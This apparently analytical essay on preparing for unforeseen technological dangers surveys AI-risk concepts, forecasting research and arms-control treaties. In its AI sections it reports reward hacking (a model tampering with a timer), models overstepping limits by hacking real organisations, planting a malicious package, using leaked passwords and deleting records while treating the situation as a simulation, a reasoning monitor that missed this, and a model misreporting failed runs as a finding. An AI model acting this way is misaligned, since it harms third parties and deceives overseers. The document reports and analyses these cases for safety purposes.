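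The American policy also has critics, who object mainly to how it treats ordinary germs. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that it could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended under an earlier order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

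It is too early to say how useful this preparation is. It has two advantages over the earlier cases. The people best placed to build the organism gave the warning, as happened with recombinant DNA but not with molecular machines. Almost nobody has to give anything up, because most of the benefits come from the molecules rather than from a living cell. The Foresight Institute's argument against bans is therefore weaker here, though a ban would still have to stop the rare person who wanted to do harm.

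### Intelligent machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, whose wartime work with Alan Turing led to the estimate of unseen types, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and so on, in a process Good called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

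Good got the date wrong. His guess that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, since today's systems are large networks loosely modelled on neurons. It is too early to judge his prediction of an intelligence explosion.

For the next half-century, people who worried about such machines had none to study, so they mostly produced concepts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine might carry out the purpose people gave it instead of the one they wanted. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources, because these help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom brought the ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added the *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or under test and stops behaving well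 once it no longer needs to.

Wiener's idea has held up best. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while crashing and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported similar behaviour in a far more capable model. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. When METR asked the model whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

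That answer also suggests that many early writers were wrong to expect that programmers would write down a machine's goal and that explaining ordinary human wishes to it would be among the hardest parts. Companies instead train models on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a good deal about what people mean, and then reward them for doing tasks well, so nobody writes down the final goal. Bostrom's version has held up better than most because he expected an advanced system to understand its makers' intentions perfectly well and worried that it would not be motivated by them. The o3 case looks like a small example of this problem.

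Writers also expected the makers of a powerful AI to keep it in a sealed "box", and debated whether it could persuade a guard to let it out. Instead, companies connected their models to the internet and sold access to them. Some writers expected a single project to leap ahead of the world almost overnight. So far, several companies have advanced at roughly the same pace, which gave researchers years to study weaker systems before stronger ones appeared. These developments made much of the early planning for one secretive laboratory less useful, though a sudden leap could still happen.

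### The intrusions of 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, unintentionally tested these ideas. It regularly asks its models to break into practice computers and find hidden text, to measure how dangerous their hacking skills are. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected.

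Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth case from January. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to place a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider that the library had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

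Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the model from partway through the recorded run and altering the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

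Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

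This fits Wiener's and Omohundro's warnings fairly well. The exercise rewarded finding the text, nobody had stated which systems were off limits, and the model sought money, accounts and passwords because they would help it reach the text. It fits the treacherous turn much less well, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between copies. Anthropic was judging its own products and had already withdrawn its July view that the models had simply been mistaken, so an independent investigation by METR should carry more weight.

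Bostrom suggested early on that an AI might behave well if it suspected it was living in a simulation, in case its makers were watching. Mythos 5 instead used the possibility that it was in a simulation as a reason to stop worrying about harm.

From these concepts, researchers knew roughly what kind of failure to expect, but not where it would appear. Anthropic had seen and described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. But it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits, and its checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe. The January intrusion went unnoticed until August because the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. A later search covered about 481 million.

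Anthropic has since built a test of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so the figures may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

The company also checked which safeguards would have caught the original intrusions. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic believes that none of the four cases would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is the same physical containment that the biologists at Asilomar asked for in 1975.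 This containment would not have helped in a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where British government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions.

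## Can general intellectual capacity be built in advance, and does it help?

When AI models broke into real companies in 2026, researchers already had names for much of what went wrong, because a few people had spent decades thinking about machines that pursue a goal too single-mindedly. None of them had a hacking exercise in mind. Similarly, people who learn now to think well about unfamiliar problems might be useful later against dangers that no one has named yet.

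"Intellectual capacity" covers several things a society needs: individuals with good judgement, a stock of concepts and people trained to use them, research groups free to study neglected questions, and institutions that turn knowledge into decisions. Each needs separate evidence, and the evidence on judgement is by far the best.

### Training judgement

In 2011 IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a tournament in which university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, who ran the project, report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that it beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts, partly by training forecasters to avoid common errors of reasoning.

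*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments, which covered 199 questions over two years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the 60 best performers formed five elite teams of "superforecasters".

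The project measured error with the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, it takes the gap between the forecast and what happened, squares it, and adds up the results. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. On a yes-or-no question, always answering 50% scores 0.5. These were the average scores in the second year, according to when people made their forecasts:

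| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, trained people working alone had about 8% less error than untrained people working alone. Untrained teams had 18% less and trained teams 28% less. That is a good result for 45 minutes of training, though trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the first or last week. The true effect of training may be a little larger, because some of the "untrained" group had taken a different course the year before.

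Superforecasters made about half the error of untrained people working alone, but it's hard to say why. They had already proved to be good forecasters, and they also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group of equally good forecasters working on their own. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance in the same broad field as the best sign of a good forecaster, followed by frequent updating and time spent thinking, with training lower. A government that wants better forecasts should probably start by scoring people's forecasts, then give those who do well time to think and update.

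It is unclear how much this helps with unknown dangers. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a later study by Mellers and others, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Even 300 days is short when a new technology may take decades to arrive. Forecasters also had questions written for them and regular scores to learn from, which they would not have for a danger nobody has identified.

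Even within the tournament, good habits did not protect anyone from a real surprise. One question was whether there would be a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than untrained individuals.

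Trained judgement is likely to help most after the first signs of a danger appear, because the problem then becomes a series of short-range questions, such as whether an outbreak will reach ten countries by June. These are similar to the questions the project tested.

### Concepts, and people who know how to use them

The scientists who worked out nuclear winter came to it from other subjects. If it takes five years to train a specialist, and a danger becomes urgent two years after the first warning, everyone who works on it in time will have trained for something else. So the people and ideas needed in an emergency have to exist beforehand, when nobody can tailor them to it.

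*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same argument to political leaders. If humans stay in charge while AI speeds up research, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to learn the relevant background once events are moving fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have made a quite different and much riskier decision.

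The evidence that a stock of concepts helps comes from cases like these, which may be unrepresentative because successes attract attention. Nobody has counted the specialists whose knowledge was never needed in an emergency. Concepts can also mislead, as when writers on AI spent years debating how to keep a machine in a sealed box that no company ended up building. MacAskill and Moorhouse think conceptual breakthroughs are even harder to predict than new technologies, so any curriculum written today would probably omit some of the ideas people will need. Training a few people in each of many subjects seems better than teaching many people the same list.

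### Research groups that study neglected questions

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is the best-known attempt to bring such people together in one institution. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and ran it until it closed in April 2024. Its researchers studied questions that few university departments would have hired anyone to study. They developed the three layers of defence against extinction, the formula for the risk that a safety argument is wrong, and the case for treating unprecedented technological risks as one class. Bostrom also wrote *Superintelligence* there, and Ord wrote *The Precipice*.

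Most of this work concerned dangers that someone had already described, so it is indirect evidence about dangers no one has yet described. But the layers and the formula apply to any danger, including AI, pandemics and asteroids. No one can know how much of this work would have appeared anyway, but the subject was so small in 2005 that some of it would probably have come years later than it did.

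In its own account, the institute attributed its closure to growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. By that account, the institute still had money and questions to study, but it depended on a single host that had other priorities. Several smaller groups with different hosts and funders would have been safer, as Wildavsky's argument for variety suggests.

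The ideas survived because they were in print, and other groups have taken up the work. In Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls for more researchers and expects many of his own proposals to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. A research group can admit this more easily than a ministry can, which is one reason to have such groups.

Research can help only if someone in government listens to it. There is little evidence that research changes decisions, as Singapore's experience with foresight suggested, and better research may not fix this. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by consulting impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology.

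### Should people wait for AI to do the thinking?

MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the objection that training people and funding institutes is a waste if AI will soon do this work far better. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, someone who searches by hand today will make a difference only until the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed theirs. Similarly, a scholar could spend ten years developing ideas about future dangers and then see an AI system produce better ones in an afternoon.

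They argue that waiting is a mistake under any of these conditions:

- **The danger arrives before AI can handle it.** A group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, for example, and would then control whatever more capable AI came later.
- **The chance to act closes early.** Countries are now forming norms about autonomous weapons, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change.
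- **The work takes years whatever the AI can do.** Negotiating a treaty, training people and replacing a country's leaders all fall under this heading.
- **Agreement is possible only while the winner is unknown.** Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever one wins will no longer have a reason to share.
- **Early work makes AI advice available sooner.** Governments may be slow to use it because of rules on purchasing and data privacy, or because officials don't trust it.

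When none of these conditions holds, they are happy to wait. They expect advanced nanotechnology to come late in the process and see limited value in preparing for it now, though they still want a few people to know the subject.

An unnamed danger is hard to sort this way, because nobody knows whether it will come before or after AI that could deal with it. The argument for starting slow work early is the easiest to apply, since training people or reforming a purchasing rule takes years whatever the danger is. So it seems reasonable to leave detailed research on remote technologies to later AI and work on people and institutions now. This also prepares for the possibility that AI progress stalls and people have to do the research themselves.

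### How good are AI tools at this now?

AI forecasters have quickly caught up with people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September an AI system won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on the institute's own test.

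However, tools that match the best human forecasters may not add to what everyone already knows. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the betting-market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. These tests are also short-range. The spring questions on Metaculus concerned events between January and May 2026, so none looked more than about five months ahead. People can ask the same tools longer-range questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked about a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. But it may take many years to find out how good the answers are.

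The main strength of AI forecasting systems is how much they can read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, describes a system that can do a week of human research in half an hour and that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This could matter for dangers like nuclear winter, where the clues were scattered across different fields. But according to the same source, the systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

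Hindustan Times reports that developers test their systems by giving them snapshots of old data and checking how well they would have predicted events that have since happened. Researchers could run a similar test by giving a system only what scientists knew in 1975 and asking what a nuclear war might do. An ordinary model has already read about nuclear winter, so they would need one trained only on text from 1975 or earlier.

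AI systems seem weaker at choosing what to investigate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

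In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model ran a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Someone who relied on a tool like this to look for new dangers might get many false alarms.

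Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports a similar weakness in an experiment where 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks choosing their own hypotheses within broad themes and writing up the results. Their studies were more rigorous than comparable human papers, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small variations on existing tests, so a community like this would be good at checking known dangers but poor at finding unknown ones.

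Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. But AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics, as Telling the Future notes, and that takes a great deal of originality. In mathematics, though, somebody has usually stated the problem precisely beforehand and a computer can often check the answer, whereas nobody has stated the problem when a danger is unknown.

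These weaknesses may not last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for some kinds of programming. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Anyone whose long-term plans depend on AI's limits should recheck those limits every few months.

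### The danger of relying on one tool

If every government consults the same AI system, they will all miss whatever it misses. Using several systems helps less than one might hope. Suppose each of two systems overlooks a given danger 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both overlook it 4% of the time. But if the second fails in three-quarters of the cases where the first does, both overlook it 15% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than with one system.

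Some evidence suggests that AI systems share blind spots. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* tested how well AI agents follow company policies. It reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same task, they made at least one identical mistake 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka is a vendor and the tasks were office work, so the numbers may not carry over to research on future dangers. Still, laboratories train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so one would expect shared errors.

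Adding more systems at random doesn't solve the problem either. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Combining good systems with people who have different sources of information and can say why they disagree seems more promising. Those people need to keep practising without the tool, or after a few years they will have no independent opinion. An adviser that flatters its user is also a risk, because it would tend to confirm what the user already believes about which dangers matter.

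### Choosing which knowledge arrives first

Intellectual capacity might do more good if people developed the protective kinds first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, a vaccine that works against many viruses should ideally exist before anyone can easily design a new virus. *Differential intellectual progress* extends the idea to knowledge in general, so that people would understand how to control a powerful system before they knew how to build it.

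The order in which AI tools are developed is not fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chance plays a large part in which AI projects get investment inside the laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building tools that check arguments, forecast events and advise officials, so that they are widely used before the most disruptive changes begin. When progress is very fast, having a useful tool just a few months earlier could provide an enormous amount of AI labour at a crucial time.

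One objection is that choosing the order requires foresight that people lack. An official in 1930 who wanted to delay the most dangerous branch of physics would have had no reason to pick the study of atomic nuclei. The choice also depends on a technology's effects, which forecasters have predicted even less accurately than whether it would arrive. Many technologies can both reduce and create dangers. An AI that helps rivals reach agreements might also help a small group plan a coup.

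The objection is strong against any attempt to classify all of science as safe or dangerous, but weaker against speeding up things that would help with almost any danger, such as air filters, better ways to detect unfamiliar substances, or methods for verifying that a country is keeping a promise. We can see the use of these without predicting a particular invention. They won't help with everything, and some will turn out to be useless.

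Slowing everything down would avoid the need to choose. Forethought suggests trying to slow AI-driven progress as a whole, which would delay many difficult decisions at once and give people more time for each. MacAskill admits that a country that slows down may fear its rival won't. But the leaders of the United States and China might both dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and each could monitor the other's factories and power stations to check that it was keeping to an agreement, although software is much harder to monitor. Speeding up a protective technology needs no such agreement, so it seems the easier place to start.

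### Does more capacity also speed up dangerous inventions?

Better-trained scientists and better AI tools will invent more of everything, including weapons. Some of the people who warned about mirror bacteria had worked towards making mirror cells, and it's hard to see how anyone could have known enough to give that warning without knowing some of what's needed to build such a cell.

Whether faster progress is harmful depends on the kind of protection needed. Suppose a dangerous technology needs 20 years of research and its remedy needs 30, leaving people exposed for ten years. If all research runs twice as fast, the technology arrives after ten years and the remedy after 15, so the exposure falls to five years. Now suppose the protection is a treaty with a team of inspectors, which takes 15 years to set up however fast the research goes. The treaty is ready five years before the technology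 at the normal pace of research, but five years after it at double the pace.

General capacity therefore looks most valuable where it speeds up the slow parts of protection, such as noticing harm, reaching agreement and carrying out decisions. Adding researchers to every field is less certain to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one reason to be more optimistic about it: societies seem to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars as they grow richer. That extra caution helps against known dangers, but even a rich society can't pay for protection from a specific danger it hasn't noticed.

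Training in judgement carries less of this risk than training in laboratory methods, but it still carries some, because good forecasts also help a weapons programme. A country that mostly wants the protective effect could begin by training staff at its regulators and disaster agencies, though some of them may later leave for better-paid jobs in the industries they regulated.

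## How can rules be written for technologies that do not exist yet?

Treaties and regulations take years to agree on, however fast research moves, so there is a case for starting before a technology arrives. But lawmakers who start early don't know the effects of what they are regulating. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

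Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing those things too.

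Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and he accepted that this flexibility usually costs a lot. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, and some future mistakes will be too small to justify the expense. Croy would make sure that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development are easy to correct.

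Croy's objection is weaker when the worst mistakes could be enormous, because even a rough idea of the stakes is then enough to justify flexibility. But Collingridge's advice has the same weakness as Wildavsky's resilience, because both rely on people surviving their mistakes and then correcting them. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) therefore want governments to investigate possible threats while the evidence is still speculative.

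Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often less severe than it sounds. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that new technologies often do harm in old ways. A new kind of factory may still emit soot, and even a disruptive invention uses the same chemical elements. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as smog from car exhaust, because they had to settle the science while an established industry disputed the findings. They have also struggled with loosely defined technologies such as AI, where a rule for the whole category can easily cover too much or too little.

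If Parson is right, existing rules will cover some dangers that nobody has thought of, and the hardest to regulate will be those that do harm in an unfamiliar way. Parson wants governments to be more willing to act before they understand a risk well, using controls they can tighten or loosen later. This would shift some power from elected legislatures to technical agencies, a drawback that Parson acknowledges.

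### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This is a *general purpose criterion*, a treaty rule that bans things by their intended use instead of listing them, and so covers later inventions without amendment. Biologists first put joined DNA into bacteria in 1973, a year after the convention opened for signature, and the convention already covered weapons made that way. It would also cover a weapon made from mirror bacteria.

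The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same test to toxic chemicals. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but waterworks need it, so banning it would do more harm than good. The convention allows chlorine for disinfecting water but forbids its use as a weapon.

However, inspectors can identify a chemical more easily than they can determine its purpose, so the chemical convention also has three lists of substances, called schedules. Governments must declare sites that make or use significant amounts of these substances and allow international inspectors to visit them. The lists also give customs officers and chemical companies specific substances to look for, which a general ban on hostile purposes does not.

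Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, show what banning chemicals by purpose and listing specific chemicals can each do. In March 2018 attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The attack was already illegal because of its purpose, but Novichoks were not on the schedules, so the rules on declaring and inspecting listed chemicals did not apply. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add them, the first additions to the schedules.

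The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, found that his samples contained a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. A chemist can get around a list by altering a molecule, but the general purpose criterion still applies to the altered version.

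The biological convention has the broad ban but no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The ban's wide scope made the Soviet programme illegal but did not help other countries find it. Inspections might also have missed it, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

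Purpose-based rules also miss harm that nobody intends. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, but a rule against hostile intent would not have prevented their use.

### Planning to revise

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 how CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1987, while scientists were still arguing about how much damage CFCs had done, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main ones by the late 1990s. They knew the cut might be too large or too small, so they also agreed on how to change it.

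The protocol requires a new expert assessment at least every four years. Separate panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of losing it, and the technology and cost of substitutes. Governments can then tighten the limits on any substance the protocol already covers, a change the treaty calls an *adjustment*. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries is enough. An adjustment binds every member about six months after official notice, without further ratification. Adding a new substance requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

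Governments soon used this procedure. In 1990 they replaced the plan to halve CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. If governments had insisted on certainty in 1987, they might have waited years for a treaty. They would also have kept producing CFCs if they had treated the 1987 limits as final. In their 2022 assessment, the panels expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

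Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Since HFCs were not on the protocol's lists, governments needed an amendment to limit them. Some members proposed one in 2009, but the others did not agree until 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. The Kigali Amendment commits most countries to cutting HFCs by at least 80% over the following decades. The seven-year delay shows how much slower the protocol is with a new substance than with one it already lists.

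The protocol also relied too much on countries' own reports, which showed almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, after 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half or somewhat more of the rise to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

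Scientists noticed the cheating because they had kept measuring a gas that was officially no longer a concern. They were also lucky that two monitoring stations were downwind of the source, since large parts of the world have none. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its announcement.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that few treaties share. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Its success therefore doesn't show that the same procedure would work for a technology that thousands of small groups can use.

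### Why so few rules work this way

Under *planned adaptation*, regulators schedule reviews of a rule and arrange in advance to gather the evidence needed to revise it. To see how common this is, McCray, Oye and Petersen collected 32 American initiatives that were supposed to review existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment (*Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, 2010). Only five qualified as planned adaptation, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition.

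More than half of the 32 failed because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that they had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six were promises, apparently unkept, to review rules every few years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published many studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to revise a rule.

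The share among ordinary American regulations is probably much lower than five out of 32, because McCray and colleagues looked only at programmes with a reputation for reviewing rules. Their search was informal, and they thought there might be more cases.

The US air pollution programme shows what regular scientific review can achieve. Congress required a review of each standard every five years and paid for research on questions for the next one. Regulators began by limiting all airborne particles, with visible black smoke in mind. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, regulators changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. But they missed many of the five-year deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits.

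Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid planned adaptation. Companies may resist spending money to obey a rule that could soon change, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Reviewing an old rule also takes money from writing new ones. McCray and colleagues found that nobody inside the agencies had pushed for planned adaptation, and that Congress or another outside body had usually imposed it.

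In all five cases, the people who assessed the evidence did not decide whether to change the rule. For instance, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, but a different agency certifies aircraft. The board became fully independent after a scandal over faulty cargo doors, when critics said the manufacturer, the certifying agency and the White House had resisted the board's advice. It has since issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

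Scheduled reviews may be too slow if AI speeds up research. At ten times the usual pace, the four years between assessments would bring 40 years' worth of ordinary progress. A rule could instead require a review after a particular event, such as an accident or a laboratory result. The safety board already works this way by learning from crashes, but a laboratory result would be a safer trigger for a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe.

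### Banning a weapon before anyone uses it

A revisable rule may also come too late if armies already depend on a weapon, so some governments have tried to ban weapons before anyone uses them. The best-known success is a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets members add rules for new weapons.

Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986. According to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied what lasers do to the eye, how soldiers cope with sudden blindness, and whether existing law banned the weapons. They also had to answer the argument that it is better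 to be blinded than killed.

The United States still opposed a ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that in January 1995 an American delegate said a ban would cause difficulties for legitimate military lasers that outweighed any humanitarian benefit. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind someone a kilometre away.

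These products helped the campaign. Doswald-Beck writes that they ended the indifference of officials who had thought the weapons were far off, and showed that many armies would soon have them. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October, and the United States cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

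The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, including those with other combat functions. Soldiers may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, even if the lasers blind someone by accident. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but others objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol therefore bans only using and transferring the weapons.

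No country had used a permanently blinding laser in an armed conflict by 2015, according to *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). The protocol may deserve only part of the credit, since armies had other ways to achieve the same thing, such as lasers that dazzle people temporarily. In 1899, governments agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, which were then untried, but both sides fired them in the First World War.

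Blinding lasers were also much more developed than the technologies this kind of rule would ideally cover. Companies had built them, and doctors understood the injuries. The campaign to ban them succeeded in the short period between clear evidence of the harm and widespread use, when the Collingridge dilemma is probably weakest.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013, members of the same convention took up autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo to the delegates from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, presented the laser ban as a model. It argued that both kinds of weapon could spread to repressive governments and terrorists, and that both could be banned without restricting legitimate uses of the technology.

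Crootof replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. Drawing on two historical studies, Crootof listed 12 features that make a ban more likely to succeed, including a clear and narrow scope, violations that others can detect, alternatives to the weapon, and armies that do not yet have it. Blinding lasers had many of the 12. Autonomous weapons clearly had only one, an active public campaign. These weapons can react faster than any human and go where no human could survive, and a drone that picks its own targets may look identical to one with a human operator.

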